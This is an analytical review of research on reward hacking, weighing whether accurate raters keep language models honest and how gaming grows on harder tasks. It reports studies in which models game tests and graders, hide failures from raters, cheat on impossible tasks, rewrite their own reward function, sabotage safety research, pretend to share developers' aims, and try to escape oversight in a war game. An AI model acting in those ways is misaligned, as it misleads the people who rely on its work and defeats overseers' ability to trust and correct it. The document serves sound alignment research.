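The share of wrong outputs grows when q is above one half and shrinks when q is below one half. Whichever accepted output is more common becomes even more common relative to the other, though both earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues proved the same effect for policies that tie for the highest reward. The effect comes from ordinary policy gradient, which reinforces common behaviour faster. Under the constant-rate rule, two outputs with equal scores would keep the same odds. In a larger model the threshold can be anywhere, and if the first term is positive, the share of wrong outputs grows from any starting level.

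An increase in q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, doesn't always reduce accuracy, because the verifier may also be accepting more outputs. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 25%, correct accepted outputs increase from 40% to 45% of all outputs. If q rises to 40% instead, they fall to 36%.

The condition assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output and that neither the verifier nor the mix of tasks changes during training. It also assumes that training follows the exact average gradient in very small steps, with no drift penalty or sampling noise. The first assumption matters least, because without it the same condition still compares correct and wrong outputs among those the verifier accepts. The condition describes only the current moment, since all the quantities in it change as the model learns.

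Moya and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small simulations. When 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, accuracy improved throughout the period they recorded. At 30% it improved and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also tested a language model with half a billion parameters, using ordinary training steps. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right final digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

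Copying the hint was common from the start, worked on every prompt and was easier than following the rules. Zhang's models had no such shortcut, since each leaky test set missed different bugs. The two results are therefore compatible, even though both verifiers gave the wrong answers they accepted the same reward as correct ones.

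## Whether accurate raters keep a model doing the task

More accurate raters leave less reward for gaming them. Whether that keeps a model doing the task depends on what training does when gaming and doing the task earn nearly the same reward, and on whether a model that learns to game a few tasks goes on to game others.

### When honest work and gaming earn the same reward

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra argues that if training contained no case where the model could see that deceit would earn more reward, honesty would earn the same reward as playing the training game, because a model playing the training game is also honest wherever honesty earns the most reward. She finds it unclear which policy a model would learn in that case. She suspects the training game is still more likely, but she doesn't defend that view in the post.

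The general formula for the reward advantage is slightly more favorable to honesty. With no exploitable cases, the only remaining terms are the reward a model loses when it wrongly tries to fool the rater and the reward it loses by using some of its reasoning capacity to think about the rater. Both count against the rater-satisfying policy, so the honest policy would earn slightly more reward. That difference disappears if the model never wrongly tries to fool the rater and has ample reasoning capacity.

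Christiano has described a case where accurate ratings can't ensure that a model answers honestly. Suppose developers train a model to make money and also to answer questions about the world. They train it only on questions that people can answer reliably, so the ratings contain no mistakes. One policy answers each question honestly, as well as it can. Another gives the answer it predicts a person would give. Both get full marks in training. Now suppose the model has worked out from executives' recent meetings that their company is about to merge, which no person has noticed. If someone asks whether a merger is coming, the honest policy reports it, while the predicting policy says what an uninformed person would say.

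Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour the predicting policy, and accurate ratings remove only the first. First, people's answers contain predictable errors, as Yudkowsky also argued, and a policy that reproduces those errors scores higher. Second, a model may already predict people as part of its main task. It could reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas honest answers might require it to learn a new way of translating what it knows into words.

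Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, took a similar view when discussing how a company might act on her argument. Perfectly accurate reinforcement could in theory remove one of the main sources of risk, which is that training rewards a model for manipulating or deceiving its supervisors. Some risk would remain, because nobody knows how a model will generalise from training to the situations it meets in use.

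When two ways of thinking earn equal reward, the one that is more common at the start of training could win out. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, simulates a model with three ways of thinking about a task. One usually fails. The other two succeed, and are rewarded, equally often in training, but one aims to help the user and the other aims at reward. Whichever of these two was more common at the start took over. The successful runs looked the same throughout training, but on new tasks only the run that began with more of the helpful kind still behaved well.

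With a perfectly accurate rater, then, the outcome may depend mostly on the habits a model has before reinforcement learning begins.

### Whether honesty can win while earning slightly less

Real raters make some mistakes that a model can exploit, so a model that stays honest usually has to give up a little reward. Cotra conceded that training might still produce an honest model if honesty earned almost as much reward as playing the training game. In the *Appendices* to her post, she examines several reasons to expect this and finds none of them persuasive.

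One argument for expecting a model to stay honest is that honesty is simpler. A model that lies has to keep track of both what it knows and what it pretends to know, which people find tiring. Cotra replies that people find lying hard because of how they evolved, and a model needn't share that difficulty, although training that rewards honesty might produce something similar. People also lie despite the difficulty when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents do for as long as their lives depend on it.

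This reply depends on Cotra's expectation of a large gap in reward. An undercover agent has a lot to gain from lying, but a model with an average advantage of 0.03 has little to gain on most tasks. The argument from simplicity has a different weakness, because gaming can be simple too. "Find out what will score well and do that" is a short rule that covers every task, while doing what people intend may require a model to learn many separate things about what they want.

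Accurate raters may also keep a model doing the task because early lessons can last. Children are bad at stealing, so adults catch most of those who try, and many of those children grow up with a dislike of theft that stops them even when they could get away with it. A model might likewise try clumsy tricks early in training, lose reward for them, and avoid tricks from then on.

Cotra replies that the model might draw some other lesson from the same experience, such as to be curious or to avoid repetition, and she doubts that any such aversion would survive consistent and significant rewards for deceit. A model has also read a great deal before reinforcement learning starts, including papers about reward, so it might start to pursue reward almost at once. But that reading also covers following instructions and behaving decently, which could help the model settle on the intended behaviour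 just as quickly.

Some evidence suggests that earlier training partly restrains a model. Beigi and colleagues compared several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on programming tasks with incomplete tests. An instruction-trained version of Llama 3 scored highest, at 0.82, on understanding how wrong programs could pass. It gamed the tests in 48% of its programs, less often than the other instruction-trained models, and the researchers think its safety training partly held it back. But it still gamed the tests about as often as models without instruction training, which scored only 0.60 to 0.65 on the same measure of understanding.

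Geodesic's simulations suggest that starting with a model that rarely games may only delay gaming. In one simulation, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and gaming always succeeds. A model that starts out equally likely to do either learns to game, while one that rarely games at first learns honest work but switches to gaming with enough further training. When the simulation used small samples of attempts, as real training does, some runs that started with little gaming learned to game early because the model happened to try it. These results depend on the assumption that honest attempts never succeed more than 80% of the time, so gaming always has an advantage.

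A third argument is that neural networks have repeatedly generalised better than theory predicted, so they may also behave better than theory predicts. Cotra answers that they have been surprisingly good at earning high reward, and she expects the behaviour that earns high reward to differ from good behaviour. She considers it dangerous to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a model that transforms the world, yet fall short in the particular way that keeps the model honest.

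She also describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model can recognise the colour red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would learn to approach purple ones instead. If they could predict such departures from the highest-scoring behaviour many times, in many areas, she would take seriously a prediction that training will produce honesty even when another behaviour scores higher.

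Training that falls short of the highest score doesn't need such a precise explanation. A model may never try the behaviour that would have earned more, as when one model in the arithmetic experiments never wrote "python". This protects honesty even without any special preference for it, but the protection weakens as developers train for longer and models try more things.

Cotra argues that better raters wouldn't remove the incentive to game feedback, even if each group of raters were replaced by a better-informed one. In her example, a model talks to 8-year-olds while 11-year-olds rate its honesty, then talks to 11-year-olds while 14-year-olds rate it, and so on. The model might learn that someone better informed is always checking and that honesty is the safe choice. Cotra thinks a capable model would instead realise that the series has to end, and would act as if the best-informed raters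 its developers could find were judging every answer. It would still avoid any lie those raters could catch.

### Treating lost reward as evidence against honesty

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a way to combine these arguments. They describe a model's behaviour as the result of many patterns inside it, each of which influences its actions in certain situations. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours whatever actions the model expects to bring about some result. They use the term to predict behaviour and don't assume that a network contains a separate part for each motivation.

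The main example is a model that writes programs and earns reward for every test it passes, plus a score from a reward model. A model motivated to pass only the correct tests, or to do what the developers intended, earns less than the maximum because it could also pass the mistaken tests and tailor its programs to what the reward model scores highly.

Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

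- The model may aim at reward itself, or at something closely tied to it.
- It may have a long-term goal of its own and seek high reward so that developers will keep and use it.
- It may have a collection of narrower motivations that together cover every source of reward, such as passing tests in programming and agreeing with the user in conversation.

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that losing reward makes the intended motivation less likely to prevail but doesn't rule it out. They compare this to Bayesian inference, in which the odds of a hypothesis depend on how likely it was to begin with and how well it fits the evidence. If honesty starts out 1,000 times as likely as aiming at reward, and the reward from training multiplies the odds in favour of aiming at reward by 100, honesty is still ten times as likely. The formula for training with a drift penalty has the same structure, with the starting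 log-odds as the initial belief and the advantage divided by β as the evidence.

Cotra and the optimists therefore disagree partly about numbers. She expects the evidence from reward to be overwhelming. Someone who expects accurate raters would give it less weight, and could argue that the odds of the model trying to do the task start high. Developers describe the intended behaviour to the model, and the human writing it learned from is full of people trying to be helpful. But Mallen and Shlegeris note that a single general aim may take up less of a network than many specific ones. They also expect the influence of imitating people to decline as developers do more reinforcement learning.

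The comparison does not hold if the order of events matters a great deal. For example, a model that loses reward for a crude trick early might never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris find this somewhat plausible, and say their approach would then be little help in predicting what a model learns.

### Doing the task with a few exceptions

The choice so far has been between a model that always does the task and one that always aims to satisfy its rater. A model could also generally do the task but learn a few exceptions where doing something else earns more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris briefly mention this as a way for intended motivations to survive alongside weaker unintended ones. Each exception the model learns reduces the reward advantage it could have gained by switching to a general policy of satisfying the rater.

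In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 50 were exploitable and gaming earned an extra 0.6 on each. Suppose 40 of the 50 involve tables with unclear dates, where the rater prefers a confident guess, and the other 10 have nothing in common. A model can learn the single exception "guess unclear dates" without learning what a rater is.

| Policy | Tasks gamed | Extra reward over always doing the task |
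|---|---|---|
| Always do the task | 0 | 0 |
| Do the task, but guess unclear dates | 40 | 24 |
| Satisfy the rater everywhere | 50 | 30 |

The general policy gains 30 points over a model that hasn't learned the exception, but only 6 points, or 0.006 per task, over one that has. If reasoning about the rater also lowered the score by 0.01 per task, the 30-point gain would shrink to 20, and the general policy would score lower than the model that has learned the exception.

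The exception still does harm, because users get guessed dates in 40 tables. But there is no obvious reason for the habit to spread to medical advice or security work, while there is one for a general aim of satisfying raters to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model studied at Anthropic that gamed programming tasks but behaved well in conversation, which shows such a division is at least possible.

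They doubt that exceptions will be enough, mainly because exceptions fail on new kinds of task. A habit of guessing dates doesn't help a model with a task it has never seen. If the model can work out what would score well there, training rewards that reasoning, and rewards it again on the next new task. They compare this to how language models learn general rules of language, which help with every text, rather than just memorising their training texts. Still, developers might use only a handful of reward functions, each with its own recurring mistakes. One exception per reward function could then earn nearly all the available reward.

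### When a general aim beats local habits

Cotra made an informal version of this argument about new tasks. Some researchers had proposed training on very varied tasks so that different raters' mistakes would cancel out. In one experiment, a program trained to collect only yellow gems in a maze learned to go after yellow objects. Training with gems of many colours would probably have taught it to look for gems. Cotra accepted that varied raters might make a model less sure of what it could get away with. But she thought variety would also make it more useful for a model to work out how to earn reward in each new situation, since fixed habits would fail more often.

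*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns this into a mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. The average reward is

average reward = w × G + (1 − w) × L

where w is the share of attempts that include such reasoning, G is the average reward of those attempts and L is the average reward of the rest. L reflects local habits, which may be honest skills or learned exceptions, so a victory for local habits isn't always a victory for honesty. Both G and L improve with practice, and both can eventually reach the maximum.

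When a model trains on one kind of task, reasoning about reward can displace local habits in two ways. It may earn more reward at the start and take over before local habits improve enough to match it, or it may start level with them and improve much faster. When a model trains on many kinds of task, the result also depends on transfer, which is how much practice on one kind of task changes behaviour on others.

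A simplified calculation shows how these quantities interact. Suppose that on every kind of task, reasoning about reward starts with a reward gap of g over local habits, and the gap shrinks at a rate k as the habits improve. Added up over the whole of training, the gap on one kind of task comes to g / k. Under ordinary policy gradient, a behaviour that starts at odds of N to 1 against needs a total of roughly N to reach even odds. If reasoning about reward transfers fully between tasks and local habits don't transfer at all, the number of kinds of task it needs is about

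number of kinds ≈ N × k / g

The table uses a starting gap of 0.3 and a rate of 0.01, so each kind of task contributes 30. Half transfer means practice on one kind of task strengthens reasoning about reward half as much on each of the other kinds.

| Starting odds against reasoning about reward | Kinds of task needed, full transfer | Kinds of task needed, half transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 34 | 67 |
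| 10,000 to 1 | 334 | 667 |
| 100,000 to 1 | 3,334 | 6,667 |

When reasoning about reward starts ten times as rare, it needs about ten times as many kinds of task. The full model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar pattern, a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. A more accurate rater helps by reducing the gap. Halving it doubles the number of kinds of task needed, but developers would lose that benefit if they then doubled the number of kinds they train on.

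How well local habits transfer matters just as much. If honest skills carried over to new tasks as fully as reasoning about reward does, more variety would close the gap faster by the same factor, and in this simplified version it would make no difference. Many useful skills, such as arithmetic and careful reading, do carry over well.

Even if raters never made a mistake, a model might still earn more reward by reasoning about them. When instructions are vague, considering what a rater will check can be a good way to work out what the task requires. The model would then be doing the task as intended, but for a reason that might lead it to do something else when the rater is wrong or absent.

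*Physics of RL* presents these results as hypotheses. It assumes that every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, that practice at one kind never improves the other, and that effects from different tasks simply add up. The post proposes testing the theory on language models in which researchers can measure the gap, the starting frequency and the transfer. Until someone measures these, their values in a real training run are unknown.

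### Experiments on how far gaming spreads

The theory leaves open whether a real model that gains from some rater mistakes will learn separate exceptions or a general aim. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), produced a clear case of a general aim. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and marking down answers that tell people to see a doctor. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and papers describing these mistakes, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

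The model also began to exploit the other five, though training had never rewarded it for doing so. It even exploited mistakes it had only just read about, which a model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not have done. In one test, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of computer code, and asked it about a new solar panel. The model put part of its answer in a needless code block. Across such tests, it was more likely to follow a preference when the article attributed it to reward models than to another group, such as mathematicians.

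Much of the result came from the experiment's design. The invented documents told the model that all 52 behaviours had something in common, a connection a model would otherwise have to discover. Without the documents, the spread was much weaker. The researchers also showed the model about 70,000 examples in which it exploited the 47 mistakes wherever possible. These examples made it easier for the model to start trying the behaviour, though a version without them still learned the general aim. A rater with 47 reliable mistakes is also far from accurate. The experiment shows that a model can connect known mistakes into one aim, but it provides little evidence about whether two or three rare ones would be enough.

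In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training, using programming tasks chosen because their tests could be fooled. As Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise the results in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to fool the tests also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. None of this earned reward in the programming tasks. The researchers also gave the models hints about how to fool the tests, which made fooling the tests much more common at the start than it would be for a model that had to find the tricks itself.

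Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so a correct program would usually fail. The prompt described ways to pass, such as ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to game the tests, it did so on nearly every problem by the end, and its misbehaviour scores on unrelated evaluations rose at about the same time. The model didn't become more misaligned in runs where it never learned to game the tests. Misbehaviour scores were also lower when the model was trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed.

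That comparison supports the case for accurate raters, since closing the loopholes removed the source of the spread. But it compares a rater that is almost always exploitable with one that isn't exploitable in the known ways. A test with loopholes in 1% or 5% of problems would be more informative about nearly accurate raters.

Another of their comparisons shows that reward alone doesn't determine how far gaming spreads to a model's other behaviour. When the prompt said that gaming the tests was acceptable, the model still learned to game them, but it otherwise behaved about as well as a model that had never learned to. Gaming may therefore spread because the model learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, and may spread less when gaming breaks no rule. If so, a few rewarded violations could matter more than their share of the reward suggests, though this experiment doesn't test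 that.

Gaming learned on some tasks can also spread to others, but rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that became easier and easier to game. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do, but in fewer than 1% of attempts. Further training to stop the gaming didn't eliminate the behaviour. The review rates the evidence as weakly positive, partly because ordinary training might never present tasks in such an order.

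The best evidence from a full-scale training run comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the model saved at different points during reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its abilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

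| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so what the model had learned about the grader had a much larger effect on its behaviour late in training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the late versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early ones, though the strength of the trend varied. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, the same kind of measure rose from 33 to 86 points after training that rewarded gaming.

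Højmark and colleagues didn't measure how often o3's graders were wrong in training, so their results can't show whether more accurate graders would have prevented the trend. They do show that a model can behave well because of what it expects a grader to reward. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when the documents said the grader valued honesty, even though they also said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. An accurate rater could get honest work from such a model as long as the model expected the rater to notice and reward it.

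## How the advantage grows when tasks exceed what raters can judge

As models improve, developers train them on longer and harder tasks, which are also harder for raters to judge. The reward advantage of gaming feedback can then grow for three reasons: raters make more mistakes, each mistake is worth more reward because honest attempts fail more often, and models get better at recognising the mistakes they can exploit.

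If failed attempts to fool the rater carry no penalty, the advantage is the share of exploitable cases times the recognition rate times the extra reward in each recognised case. Because the three quantities are multiplied, moderate increases in all of them can have a large effect. If 5% of cases are exploitable, half of those are recognised, and each recognised case earns an extra 0.3 points, the advantage is 0.0075. Doubling each quantity raises it eightfold, to 0.06.

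The extra reward from gaming feedback can shrink as a model improves on a fixed set of tasks. In the arithmetic experiments, for example, the magic word added much less reward for a model whose honest answers usually passed. But developers tend to move on to harder tasks then, since a model learns little from tasks it always solves.

### From steady growth to a sudden change

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 5% were exploitable and gaming earned an extra 0.6 on each of those. Suppose instead that 1% of easier tasks and 30% of much harder ones are exploitable, and that the model recognises every exploitable case. With a drift coefficient of 0.01 and starting odds of 10,000 to 1 against gaming, the model switches to gaming when the advantage reaches about 0.092.

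| Share of exploitable cases | Advantage | How often the best policy aims to satisfy the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.06 | 3.9% |
| 15% | 0.09 | 45% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 94% |
| 30% | 0.18 | over 99.9% |

The advantage grows in proportion to the share of exploitable cases, but most of the change in behaviour comes as that share rises from 10% to 20%. A developer who saw the model aim to satisfy its rater at a rate of 0.2% when the share was 5% might expect a rate of about 1.2% at a share of 30%. Instead, the model would almost always aim to satisfy its rater.

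This jump depends on the model taking the same approach to all its tasks. A model that treated exploitable tasks separately would game nearly all of them even when they made up 1% of training, so its total gaming would grow gradually with their share.

The jump also happens only if the model hasn't already learned local exceptions that earn most of the extra reward. If exceptions earned 24 of every 30 available points, as in the earlier example about unclear dates, a general policy of satisfying the rater would add only 0.036 even at a share of 30%, well below the threshold.

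The jump can occur without a drift penalty, because the length of training can have the same effect. If the log-odds of gaming rise at a constant rate equal to the advantage, a run with no penalty that stops after 100 units of time gives exactly the figures in the table. A longer run would lower the threshold.

Verifiers with random errors can also produce a sudden change. Rad and colleagues expect software tests to get worse on harder programming problems, where AI models make more mistakes and the tests cover fewer of the possible ones. In the extreme, passing would have almost nothing to do with being correct, and J would fall to zero, the point at which learning stopped in their experiments. However, they simulated verifier errors by reversing verdicts at random, so they didn't measure how quickly real tests get worse as problems get harder.

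### How accuracy changes with difficulty and ability

Harder problems and stronger models cause different kinds of mistake. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers.

As problems got harder, the judges rejected more of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they accepted showed no clear trend. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answer was often wrong. About 39% of the false rejections on hard problems involved such a mistake. More false rejections can increase what a model gains from gaming even if the rate of false acceptances stays the same.

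The strength of the model that wrote a solution strongly affected how often judges wrongly accepted it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong math solutions from a weak model and 83% of those from a much stronger one. The weaker model tended to make obvious errors, such as contradicting itself. The stronger model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which made the mistake harder to see. Neither model had been trained against the judge, so deliberate gaming can't explain the difference.

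A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so the judge may still wrongly accept fewer of its solutions overall. If the weak model got half of the problems wrong and the strong model a tenth, the judge would wrongly accept 16% of the weak model's solutions and about 8% of the strong model's. But if developers then gave the strong model problems that it got wrong half the time, the judge would wrongly accept about 42% of its solutions.

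Better judges helped much less on hard problems than on medium-difficulty ones. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the judges' accuracy on correct and wrong solutions levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these judges, but they may also have to judge far more capable models.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in ability using four games. In each game, one model tried to do something that an overseer tried to stop. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time.

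They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 points above the first overseer, allowing for a chain of models in between, each overseeing the next.

| Game | What the overseer had to do | Oversight succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters was right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player with a hidden role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
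| War game | Stop an AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The same gap in general ability therefore had very different effects across tasks. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, stronger models won more often, mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those from weaker models. A more capable model therefore isn't always better at fooling its overseer. However, these models were only following instructions to deceive, and one trained against a particular overseer might do much better.

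Evidence on human raters is harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that patches passed SWE-bench tests about 24 percentage points more often than maintainers would accept them, after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the test pass rate also rose about 10 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, which would suggest that the tests were becoming less reliable as models improved. But that difference shrank to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only the leading model of each period.

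Larger tasks might show a wider gap. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and would have accepted none without further work. They estimated that fixing those four would take an average of 26 minutes each. But four patches are too few to show that the tests were worse on larger tasks, since a true acceptance rate of one half would produce this result about 6% of the time. The staff also rejected patches for inadequate tests, which the maintainers in the later study were told to ignore.

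People may have particular trouble judging subjects that the model knows more about than they do. In two studies with participants in this position, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall improvement from the forms of assistance it tested.

### When honest attempts fail more often

Harder tasks can make gaming more attractive even if the rater's weaknesses stay the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on standard and harder versions of the same tasks, with the same loopholes in both. Successful honest attempts took a median of 12 tool calls, such as running a program or opening a file, on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones. All 13 models exploited the loopholes more often on the harder versions, though the increases were too small to be reliable on their own for the two models that had never exploited them on the standard versions.

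*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in puzzles with planted ways to cheat. In Wordle, for instance, a model could read the hidden word in a file, and the researchers made the game harder by allowing fewer guesses. Cheating increased with difficulty for most of the five models and three puzzles. The researchers ran each combination only ten times, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

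The extreme case is a task that a model can't complete honestly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of its attempts at impossible programming tasks. *Breaking Bad* (2026) examined activity inside models that is associated with a task going badly. In an open Qwen model, this activity rose before the model cheated on impossible programming tasks. It rose less in a Gemma model.

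All these experiments tested models after training, so they measured a tendency to cheat rather than how much extra reward cheating would have earned in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which followed models during training, is consistent with the same explanation. Two models began to cheat when their true performance stopped improving, and others did so as it fell. Cheating may have caused some of the decline, so the timing alone doesn't show that the models cheated because they could no longer improve honestly.

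Difficulty can also protect against gaming when it makes gaming harder. The models in *Countdown-Code* cheated less on a difficult set of programming problems than on an easier one, apparently because cheating successfully was harder. This protection may be only temporary if training continues. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with hints that it could exploit instead of solving the problems. The model took longer to exploit more complex hints, but its reward eventually approached the maximum at every level of complexity.

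### When models recognise more mistakes

A model's recognition rate can rise even when the tasks and raters stay the same, as it did in the programming experiment by Beigi and colleagues. There are signs of a similar change in o3, a leading model. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 from early and late in training on tasks designed to reveal whether a model seeks reward. The models searched for files or other traces of a grader in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. The late version did so more often, and it also reasoned more about what the evaluation might be testing. This kind of reasoning was less common in GPT-5.5, a later model. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but GPT-5.5 had received safety training, which these versions of o3 had not.

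Long tasks give a model more time to discover a rater's mistakes. In one experiment by Roth and colleagues, five models each played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. Two of the models didn't cheat. The other three often took several games to find the file with the answer, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Short tests could therefore miss cheating that appears in longer work.

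### Raters who see only part of the work

On long tasks, a rater may not have time to read everything the model did. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt can run to millions of tokens, which makes quick human judgement impractical. One million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. In practice, the rater will see a summary, a log or the final result.

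Lang and colleagues model such a rater as someone who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and rates the outcome accordingly. If s is what the model really did, its reward is

reward(s) = Σ belief(s′ given what the rater sees) × true value(s′)

where the sum covers everything the model might have done, s′. If two courses of action look the same to the rater, they earn the same reward, however much their true values differ. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater weighs up the possibilities consistently and knows the true value of each, so every mistake in the model comes from what the rater can't see.

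A policy that gets the best ratings without actually being the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang and colleagues' example of installing software shows how a rater's suspicion can turn one into the other. An assistant has installed a driver and can now either stop or try to install the main program. A visible failure is 5 points worse than stopping. Suppose a hidden failure is 10 points worse, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. If no message appears, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure.

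| Rater's belief that a failure was hidden | Rating when no message appears | Rating for a visible failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | −5 |
| 60% | −6 | −5 |

With the trusting rater, hiding a failure raises the rating by 3 points, so the assistant learns to hide error messages, which is deceptive inflation. With the suspicious rater, hiding a failure no longer raises the rating, but neither does stopping honestly, because the rater can't tell the two apart. Even if the installation is almost certain to fail, the assistant gets a better rating for trying and visibly failing than for stopping. It therefore makes a pointless attempt to avoid suspicion, which is overjustification.

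In this example, the change comes at a belief of 50%. When stopping is the best choice, raters below that level reward hiding failures, while raters above it reward the pointless attempt. Telling raters to be more suspicious would replace one problem with the other.

Developers could try to correct for the rater's limited view if they knew exactly what the rater believed. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes, but not always, recovers the true values. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether error messages are on or off, so the ratings can reveal only an average of the two values, and a reward model might still overvalue switching the messages off. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the rater still couldn't tell the two cases apart.

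### Checking work and doing it

Raters can be less capable than the models they judge, because they only have to check the work, which can be much easier than doing it. For example, someone who could never find the prime factors of a very large number can still have a computer multiply two proposed factors and check whether the product matches that number.

Formal proofs are a strong example. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The check doesn't require anyone to follow the proof, so it works even for proofs that very few people could have written.

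Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so the main risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people intended. Suppose the shop owner asks for a proof that a program always puts its output in date order. A program that deletes every record would satisfy that statement, because an empty output is in order. The statement must also require that the output contain all the original records. People still have to check the statement, but a few lines of definitions are far easier to check than a long proof.

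A more capable model gains little reward from gaming a rater this accurate. Engels and colleagues describe a similar limit in simple games such as noughts and crosses, where greater intelligence gives no advantage against an opponent who plays perfectly.

This protection comes from the method of checking, and without it, mathematics can be easy to game. In Wang's experiments on school mathematics, the weakest AI judge ended up accepting 98% of wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained models on competition mathematics with an AI judge as the only rater. The reward kept rising, but true accuracy soon peaked and then fell.

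Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, call tasks crisp if they have clear criteria on which experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if they don't. Fuzzy tasks aren't always hard to judge. People can usually recognise good writing, for example, even if they can't define it. The difficult tasks are those where people's judgements are wrong in consistent ways, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that these are common in research. Many real tasks contain both kinds of work:

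| Task | What a rater can check fairly reliably | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Change to a large program | Whether it passes the tests | Whether it has other faults and is easy to maintain |
| Research paper | Calculations and whether the code runs | Whether the experiment supports the conclusion |
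| Policy advice | Quotations and published figures | What would happen under each policy |

Even experts can disagree about research. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists with doctorates used the same rubric to judge 280 attempts by AI systems to produce social-science research. Their agreement averaged 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is fairly good, but it leaves room for many conflicting verdicts, and the experts may also have made some of the same mistakes.

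Dividing research into smaller pieces doesn't always make the whole easier to check. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If they all relied on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. A rater could judge each paper's reliability correctly and still badly misjudge the evidence as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider this problem especially serious for research by AI models, because models with the same training are likely to share mistakes.

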